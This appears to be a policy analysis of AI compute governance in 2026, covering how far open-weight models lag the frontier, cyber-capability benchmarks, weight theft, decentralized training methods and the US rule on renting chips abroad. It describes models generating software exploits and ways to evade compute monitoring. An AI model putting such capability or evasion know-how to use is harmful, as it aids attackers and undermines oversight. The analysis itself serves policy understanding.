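| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 |

The 64-day and three-month figures for K3.1 Pro are the same gap measured on different dates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached K3.1 Pro's score around September 1, 64 days before November 4 and 93 days before December 3. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes better weights. Neither figure accounts for unreleased models, so the gap to the best existing model is probably larger.

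On October 16, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched where the closed frontier had been six to seven months earlier. This lag differs from Raschka's figure partly because K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. K3.1 Pro scores 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits, and GLM-5.3 scores 54.4, according to IT之家. An updated estimate of the lag would probably be shorter, but not zero, because Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91 on the same test and GPT-6 Astra scores 100.

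Cybersecurity also seems to be a particular weakness of open models. In May, Epoch AI estimated their general lag at four months, and its later estimate for cyber skills was two or three months longer. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, suggests that open models know nearly as much about security as closed ones, but lag because they are less reliable over a long operation, where a model has to recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a result.

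A joint test of Kimi K3 by the American and British government AI institutes fits this explanation. NIST reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as another possible cause.

The estimated lag also depends on which benchmarks are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train toward. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi estimated that K3 was probably six months behind, partly because it did better on benchmarks than in practice. If the index Raschka uses has the same bias, the three-month estimate is too low.

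In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI reports that the cyber lag is shrinking. It was six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months for the leading open models of mid-2026. These figures are more useful than the general lag to a government worried about cyberattacks, because they show roughly how long a hacking capability is available only through a company's service before people can download a model that has it.

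### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot took one precaution that doesn't depend on controlling the files. It removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding material. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0 percent of the problems, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the precaution, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

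The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still solves four out of five problems and does better than K3. The modest effect is unsurprising, because exploiting a flaw mostly takes programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. On the same test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 57.1.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the absolute frontier of cyber capability. The ExploitBench scores suggest that it succeeded. But this is a weak standard, because a model well behind the best closed one can still give most of its users abilities they never had.

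Removing security material from the training data should hold up better than training a model to refuse, because a user who strips out the refusals gets a model with less security knowledge. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the government institutes' tests, even before anyone altered the model. Still, anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can train it on security material from elsewhere, and the model already has the general coding skill to learn from it.

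### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights, perhaps without the developer's knowledge, gets the same thing as someone who downloads a released model, and probably needs similar hardware to run it. thezvi places K3's 2.8 trillion parameters at the upper end of possible sizes for Claude Opus and near the lower end for Mythos, so a stolen frontier model might run on anything from one server to a few. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves numerous intermediate versions, so a developer has more than one copy to guard.

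Theft of a model's weights can be worse than their release because nobody announces it, so defenders don't know what they are facing. Theft can also be easier to contain, because the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading while only a small group has them. But they would find it very hard to confirm that no other copies existed.

### Arguments over open release

Opponents of releasing powerful models stress that nobody can correct a mistake after release. Tests before release measure the model at that time, but anyone who downloads it can later give it more training, better tools and more time for each answer. A model that was safe to publish in November may not be safe with the next year's methods. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* emphasizes that safeguards are optional from the start, because no developer can enforce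 them after the download.

The main reply is that most people can't do much with 1.56 terabytes of model weights. Mozilla describes K3 as open but says most people who have it can't run it, according to Tom's Hardware. Running such a model for a whole company takes servers, engineers and security staff, and Mozilla considers this the real obstacle to wider use, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Using one across an economy takes large data centers, which a government can find.

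But a small group needs only a server or two. It may not even need those, because almost any cloud provider can sell access to an open-weight model, often for less than the developer charges. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, for example, cost $0.28 per million tokens from DeepSeek and $0.18 from the cheapest competitor, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. These providers could keep customer records, so some oversight is still possible, but it would depend on many companies in many countries instead of one, and it would miss anyone who owns or rents the chips directly.

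Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Moonshot says these models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. @IT reports that when Hugging Face was under attack in 2026, safeguards on closed models blocked its requests for help, so the company used Z.ai's open GLM model. Outside researchers can also examine an open model without asking its developer for permission.

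But attackers get the same tool and can sometimes use it faster. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received the update. The defenders had already repaired these flaws, and publishing the repairs showed where to attack. In cases like this, a better model for defenders doesn't help much unless updates also reach users sooner.

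A six-month lag would give software makers some time to search their own code with the strongest closed models before attackers can download an equivalent. But Hugging Face's experience suggests that they can't count on a closed model to help in an emergency, and AISI's figures suggest that the head start is getting shorter.

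## Models trained across many sites over the internet

Compute monitoring works best when a large training run happens in one large building. In decentralized training, machines at many sites train one model over ordinary internet links, so no single site has to be large. The biggest such run with published results, Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.5% of 10^26.

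### Why ordinary training needs one cluster

A developer with thousands of chips usually puts copies of the model on many groups of chips and gives each group different text. At each step, every group calculates a proposed change to each parameter. The groups average these proposed changes, called gradients, and all apply the average, so the copies stay identical. The chips have to exchange data several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains.

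A full set of gradients is as large as the model. For 72 billion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange transfers 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link. In the Covenant run, a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips needed about 40 seconds to compute a step. If it had exchanged full gradients after every step over such a link, it would have spent 97 percent of its time waiting.

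Home connections are much slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take 5,000 years at a typical consumer upload speed.

### Training alone between exchanges

The main solution is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers published in 2023. It works in rounds:

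1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the starting weights, and begin the next round from the result.

With M sites, the average difference is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_start − θ_m), where θ_m is the weights at site m. The simplest update is θ_new = θ_start − Δ, which averages the sites' weights. DiLoCo gets much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one.

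With DiLoCo, sites can take as many as 500 training steps between exchanges, which cuts the data they exchange 500-fold, with only a small loss of quality in the original experiments. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the loss of quality grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as many operations as a single cluster to reach the same quality, though nobody has tried training across anywhere near that many.

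Later methods also make each exchange smaller. SparseLoCo, the subject of *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), sends only the largest changes and rounds them heavily. Each site keeps a record of what it left out and adds it to later exchanges. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give the settings for that run, which sent 64 of every 4,096 values:

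- Uncompressed: 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- Compressed: 64 values × (2 bits for the value + 12 bits for its position) = 896 bits
- Reduction: 131,072 ÷ 896 = 146-fold
- One update for the whole model: about 2 gigabytes

The machines trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent 70 seconds on average exchanging updates, so they were training about 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues describe a limit of 500 megabits per second on each machine's downloads. But at that speed, downloading twenty 2-gigabyte updates would take more than ten minutes, so the real connections were probably several times faster.

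### Companies that link their own data centers

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two developments that people often confuse: a large company training a model across several of its own data centers, and many independent owners pooling their machines to train one, ideally with nobody in charge. Both use the same methods, but they create very different problems for governments.

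Large companies train models across multiple sites mainly because of electricity. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to supply in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the centers were. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

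In April 2026, Google reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google didn't say how many tokens it used, so outsiders can't estimate the compute. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

Google's version also removes DiLoCo's need for every site to wait for the slowest. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and the others catch up later. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that some chip fails every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work only 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Training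 in eight separate groups raised this to 88 percent.

Models trained with the new method scored 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for the ordinary method. This doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a 1.5-fold difference in compute may barely change such scores. The largest models in the paper's comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so the evidence for frontier models is indirect.

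Training a model across many sites does little to hide its developer, because each site still needs permits and a large power supply, and one company controls them all. However, an inspector has to count the sites together, which a rule about single data centers, like the one in the revoked US executive order, would not require.

### Runs on pooled machines

Volunteers and small firms have completed much smaller runs. Most of the figures in the table come from Lidin and colleagues, and those for Orion-100B come from Cruz's *Orion-100B*. The operation counts are 6ND estimates.

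| Run | Machines | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | up to 14, with 112 H100s in total | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/1,700 |
| Consilience (2025) | not stated | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/350 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | about 17 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/210 |
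| Orion-100B (2026) | 48, with one A100 each | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1/150,000 |

The startup Prime Intellect pretrained INTELLECT-1 on machines on different continents, but the model was weak. It scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing would score about 25 percent. Consilience, another model trained over the internet, scored 24.2 percent, slightly below that level.

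Covenant-72B was the first of these models to do well. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which took nearly twice as many operations to train. It scored lower than Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, with 80.6 against 84.3. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, as Clark points out in *ImportAI 449*, and Covenant's developers could use training text prepared since then. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* reported an earlier MMLU score of 61.1 for the model. Much of the later gain probably came from the last phase of training, when the developers switched to higher-quality text.

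At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B over the run, and a blockchain network called Bittensor paid them in its own currency. A program tested whether each update improved the model and chose up to 20 for each round. The participants used machines with eight B200s, which Cruz says rent for about $50 an hour. These machines were almost certainly in data centers, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says the participants used home internet connections. Some may have been in the same data center, since the blockchain records accounts and not physical locations. A company could have done the same training in ninety days on a single cluster of about 150 H100s, or twenty servers.

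Orion-100B had more parameters than Covenant-72B but used 700 times less compute. Its developer, Macrocosmos, meant the run only as a test of the system and stopped it after two days to save money. The run spanned five data centers in the United States. Each chip held only one part of the model and passed intermediate results to the next, so no participant needed a machine large enough for all 100 billion parameters. Training ran at about 65 percent of the speed of a similar setup in one data center.

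Which run was the largest is disputed. 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile in July 2025, over connections of one gigabit per second. But in its own comparison with Covenant, 0G calls its project a "general training framework" and describes Covenant as the working model that people can download. When 0G made the claim in March 2026, it was only starting to retrain the model publicly, and it promised to release those weights. Without weights or a token count, the claim is weak evidence that a full run took place across separate sites.

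A much larger run was supposed to follow Covenant-72B. In April 2026, the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind it, left Bittensor and called its decentralization "theatre". BlockEden.xyz reported that other participants restarted the training network from its public code and planned a trillion-parameter model for May. That plan appears to have produced no result. According to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), the training run announced at the network's own conference in September was for a model with 8 billion parameters and cost $6,500. That amount would rent one machine of the kind used for Covenant-72B for five or six days.

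Some groups are trying to train models on smaller machines. In June 2026, the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of mixed graphics processors, some of them in gaming computers, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) give each machine one block of the model with its own training goal, so the machine doesn't need results from the other blocks at every step. Their best small model performed almost as well as one trained normally, but they trained it on a single computer. A run over the public internet did considerably worse.

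Covenant-72B therefore still seems to be the largest completed run in late 2026. Its training compute is above the EU's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models but only about one-twentieth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

### How far internet training can grow

Getting enough chips will probably be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. Epoch AI reviewed the available methods in December 2025 and concluded that frontier-scale training over the internet is likely to be technically feasible, but it doubts that decentralized projects can collect enough chips this decade.

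One of Covenant's machines performs about 3.1 × 10^22 operations in ninety days, including the pauses for exchanges, according to Covenant's own figures. A run of 10^26 operations over the same period would therefore need around 3,200 machines, which would cost about $350 million to rent. If the loss of quality keeps growing as Epoch AI's extrapolation assumes, the model would be only about as good as one trained in a single cluster with a fifth of the operations.

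Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how much computing power a network might gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network of that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4. Bitcoin's network represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. The Folding@home comparison may be too generous, since Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training use computers very differently. The Bitcoin comparison depends on somebody paying participants as reliably as Bitcoin does.

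Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training compute grew 5-fold a year. At those rates, decentralized runs would have caught up in about five and a half years. But Covenant-72B took less than twice as many operations as Consilience, which was already among the largest decentralized runs at the time of the estimate. Unless someone has completed a much larger run without announcing it, growth in 2026 was far below 20-fold.

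Even a network that never grows can train more capable models as training methods come to need less compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the rate used earlier, a run the size of Covenant-72B could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations in about three years, or in about five if it falls threefold a year. The wait could be much longer if the better methods stay secret or need larger runs.

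### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does, because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. A machine with a copy of the model can do this alone and send back only the text of its attempts, which takes up a few tens of kilobytes per 10,000 tokens. The machines that update the weights still have to send out new versions of the model, but Epoch AI explains that the machines generating attempts can keep working with a copy that is 2 to 5 updates old.

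Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run known at the end of 2025. It started from QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that Alibaba had already trained. More than 800 machines ran the model to generate attempts at problems, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated its weights. Most of the work could therefore run on scattered hardware, although each machine still needed enough memory to run the model.

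Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They can't tell whether decentralization caused this, since other reinforcement learning projects have had similar trouble. Prime Intellect used a centralized setup for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3. Epoch AI still expects the decentralized training of INTELLECT-2 to lead to larger decentralized runs, but so far Prime Intellect's choice suggests that a developer with access to a single cluster prefers to use it.

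The method could matter more now that people can download strong models. Scattered machines that start from published weights can skip pretraining, the stage they handle worst, and go straight to the stage that added so much to o1 and o3. But for a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, every participant would need a powerful server just to run a copy.

### What changes for governments

Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to benefit most from training across sites, because these companies can adopt any useful method that smaller groups invent and have far more chips to use it on. They also think export controls on chips will stay relevant, because low-communication training changes where the chips can be without reducing the number a developer needs.

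They worry mainly that pooled training could let more groups produce capable models. This would matter most if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so, because a community could then train a replacement. They also worry that a government could not shut down a training run. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate among themselves and continue when some leave, so no company or person could carry out an order to stop.

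No training network had reached that point in 2025. Covenant-72B still relied on a validator to choose the updates and on one company, Cloudflare, to store them, so intervention might have been possible at either point. But the network restarted after its main developer left, which suggests that removing one organization might not be enough to stop it.

Low-communication methods also make it more practical to split a training run among several cloud providers, none of which can see that the total exceeds a compute threshold. Kryś and colleagues argue that providers will need to share information to detect such runs, and that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly.

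Kryś and colleagues see benefits too. Collectively owned models could keep a few companies from controlling AI. Organizations such as hospitals or carmakers might let a model learn from private records that never leave their own computers. The researchers think governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralized models stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve in the meantime.

### Possible responses and their costs

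Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, discusses several responses, including a proposal by Rahman (2026) to limit the memory of any cluster that operates without monitoring. In DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every site holds a whole copy of the model and the data structures used to train it, which together take 16 bytes per parameter by a common rule of thumb. That comes to 1.15 terabytes for Covenant-72B and 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. A memory limit would therefore restrict the size of the model that unmonitored sites could train together, however many took part.

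The limit would also affect people who only want to run a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs more than 1.56 terabytes, so a limit low enough to rule out another Covenant-72B would put every cluster that can run K3.1 Pro under monitoring. The limit also works only if each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, which was not the case in Orion-100B.

Governments could instead lower the number of chips that an owner may keep without monitoring. Barnett acknowledges that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive. If the limit were thousands of chips, inspectors would deal with a few large companies, but if it were a few dozen, they would also have to visit universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

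Internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer typical of a shared training run. They would have to examine the traffic of many customers who have nothing to do with AI, and Barnett doubts that this would catch a competent adversary. He also suggests giving the task to intelligence agencies, which could investigate particular groups without inspecting every small cluster. The public would then find it hard to check how well the search worked or whom it affected.

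Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of chip memory. Such controls would still affect sites that rarely communicate with each other, because each site needs fast connections between its own chips. They would not affect equipment that people already own.

Restricting research on these training methods would be harder to justify to industry. Google developed its version largely to keep training when chips fail and to use older chips alongside new ones, which any company with large data centers would want to do.

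## Chips rented abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A developer can train a model on chips in another country. It rents a cluster in a data center there, sends its code and training text over the internet, follows the run from its own office and downloads the weights at the end. An inspector could count every chip in a Malaysian data center and still not know that the model being trained there belongs to a company in Beijing.

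Renting also seemed to escape US export law, which deals mainly with goods. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted sales of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In May 2026 it confirmed that this includes Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips therefore appeared able to rent them in nearby countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers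 of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

When the White House's Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, he also said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and used other GB300s in Thailand. The GB300 is part of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which US law restricts for Chinese companies. Kratsios cited information held by the US government and said the chips in Thailand were probably for training, The Insider reports. He gave no concrete evidence for this either.

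The Information, relying on unnamed sources, reported separately that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on Blackwell chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers because no single provider had enough, and its engineers improved the connections between the data centers. This reporting supports the claim about the type of chip but doesn't confirm the claim about Thailand, though a Chinese provider can own data centers abroad.

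There is better evidence that Moonshot rents chips abroad in general. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The Information reported in November that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips overseas than other Chinese developers do.

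### What the rule covers

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It applies to data centers anywhere outside the United States that give chip access to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up over all the chips a data center makes available to such companies.

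To find a chip's processing performance, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 989 trillion 16-bit ones:

- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- 16-bit: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H100s needed to exceed the limit: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

The measure is almost the same for either format, which avoids a weakness of thresholds that count operations. It also measures speed instead of a running total, so a seller can check it before any training begins. National Law Review estimates that 223 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips would exceed the limit.

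The table shows how long various training runs would take on 757 H100s, just under the limit. It assumes 400 trillion useful operations per second from each chip, as in earlier sections. The DeepSeek-V3 row instead uses the 2.8 million H800 chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its final run. H800s calculate as fast as H100s.

| Training run | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (4.8 × 10^23 operations) | 18 days |
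| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months |
| A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations | about 13 months |
| Kimi K3's pretraining (assumed 1.9 × 10^25 operations) | 2 years |
| A run of 10^26 operations | 10 years |

Without a license, a Chinese company can rent enough chips abroad to repeat the pretraining that made DeepSeek famous, but not enough to build a new model of Kimi K3's size quickly enough to compete. The rule barely affects small projects, such as training a small model on another model's answers or running one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

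The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so a company can't avoid the limit simply by using several sites. Data centers are linked if they share work as one pooled resource, and a digital link is enough. Sites that train one model together using the low-communication methods described in the previous section seem to fit this description.

The rule requires a license in four situations:

- A seller supplies advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center that it knows gives the targeted companies more than the limit.
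- An operator starts giving them that much access on chips it already has. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody moves them.
- An operator that was already providing such access wants to continue after February 17, 2027.
- A seller ships advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. US-owned recipients are exempt if the seller files monthly reports.

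Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also includes the United Arab Emirates in the list of countries, with an exception for approved companies. BIS decides applications for data center licenses case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop. It also does not cover data centers inside the United States, since chips installed there have not been exported.

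### What sellers and operators must know

Whether a company must obtain a license depends on what it knows, and US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A company selling to a data center therefore has to check who the data center's customers are. It must obtain records of the operator's identity checks, including whether people or companies in the targeted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the users. If the operator can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use until the seller resolves the doubt.

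Access through an intermediary counts too, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Holland & Knight notes that, under the rule's preamble, chips rented by a customer from another country may count toward the limit if the customer trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The operator would then need to know both who owns its customer and what the customer is doing for others.

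Renting makes it harder to link a data center to the developer using its chips, and these checks strengthen that step in compute monitoring. Their quality depends on thousands of private companies in countries where BIS has no police. Some of those countries' governments may help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

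The new rule's legal basis is less secure than its design. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the new rule without that act. BIS also now says its 2023 rule has always covered data centers where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power, and it urges companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. That position is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice about cloud services. A court could narrow the new rule, but operators that want more Nvidia chips have a strong reason to comply in the meantime.

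### How short of chips Chinese developers are

Chinese developers' own accounts suggest that they have reason to fear this rule. They would have little reason to if cheaper training, distillation and open weights had made large clusters unimportant. These accounts are the strongest evidence from 2026 that hardware still limits who can build the largest models.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, spoke to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed it, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that firms that invested in the company told China's National Business Daily it was genuine. Liang said that only a lack of computing power was stopping DeepSeek from training larger models. To train one as large as the biggest in the world, he would need 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, not counting chips for research. Transformer's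 *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Huawei could give him 16,000, or 8 percent of the Ascend chips he would need. Huawei expected to make 750,000 for all its customers in 2026, so one such cluster would take more than a quarter of them. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years.

These figures need some care because Liang was explaining to investors why his company trailed its American rivals, and a shortage of chips is a more comfortable explanation than a shortage of talent. He also did not explain how he calculated his ratio of four Huawei chips to one Nvidia chip, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* stresses.

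He was also describing the largest models, and a developer can reach the frontier with less computing power. A B300 has about 3.4 times the official performance rating of an H100, so 50,000 of them could perform very roughly 5 × 10^26 operations in ninety days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a fifth of that. Liang put DeepSeek's own stock at about 20,000 chips of the H100's generation or the equivalent, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Those could perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in ninety days, which is in the range used to train many Claude models. But DeepSeek would have to stop its research and stop serving customers to use them all for one run, and it doesn't have Anthropic's methods.

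Moonshot faces a more immediate problem. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The person who knows its operations told Reuters that if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027, and capacity inside China could not replace the lost computing.

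Only one anonymous person has described this forecast, and it assumes a complete cutoff, which the rule doesn't impose. Nobody can yet observe the rule's effect on releases, because existing operators have until February to get licenses. Better defenses against distillation are also slowing Chinese developers, which will make the two effects hard to separate. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. A source blamed the delay partly on those defenses and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, expects that losing another company's answers will soon hurt post-training, and that losing rented chips will hurt the pretraining of the next flagship model.

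The companies' actions are stronger evidence of a chip shortage than their forecasts. Moonshot has looked harder for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. It also stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of K3's release because demand had used up so much of its capacity.

### Whether scarcity makes developers efficient

Critics of chip controls reply that developers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently. Their usual example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, in about 57 days if the chips ran without interruption. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that the company says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. Liang argued that ordinary companies have little reason to make their models cheap to run, whereas DeepSeek puts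 cost first.

The size of the remaining gap partly supports this reply. Liang said DeepSeek was working with a twentieth of the computing power available in the United States. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a twentyfold shortage should leave a developer about 20 months behind. But by most estimates in earlier sections, the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind. Distillation and methods borrowed from the leaders account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

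Still, becoming more efficient doesn't make chips less valuable to a developer. Liang wants lower costs so that he can train a larger model on the same chips. Z.ai was working on its 3-trillion-parameter model when it released the efficient smaller one. By January 2025, Chinese researchers and investors at a private meeting had reached a similar view, translated in *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They expected everybody to work on efficiency in the short run, but thought no company would have enough compute in the long run. Developers can also become efficient without being short of chips, as Anthropic's low training totals show.

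### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

The other reply is that controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. Liang said export controls had helped create an opening for domestic chips and that Nvidia could not prevent its replacement, according to 張's *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解*. By September he was calling the use of Huawei and other Chinese chips for training one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets, with deliveries due between late 2026 and early 2027, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026). Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850 percent in the first half of the year. Huawei plans to release a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in early 2027 and further generations in 2028 and 2029, according to Cumhuriyet's *Huawei, yeni mikroçip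 ve altyapı sistemini tanıttı*.

The controls probably have this effect, though they are not the only cause. Beijing has also discouraged companies from using Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. The protection was also incomplete, because since January 2026 the US government has been willing to consider sales to China of chips as powerful as the H200 (Baker McKenzie, *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*).

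The effect is also slow. Liang thinks the obstacle is now how many chips Huawei can make, rather than software. He puts Huawei's best system about two years behind Nvidia's. Buyers of large Chinese AI servers reportedly wait up to six months. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the leading developers' performance. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones in the near term, but Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

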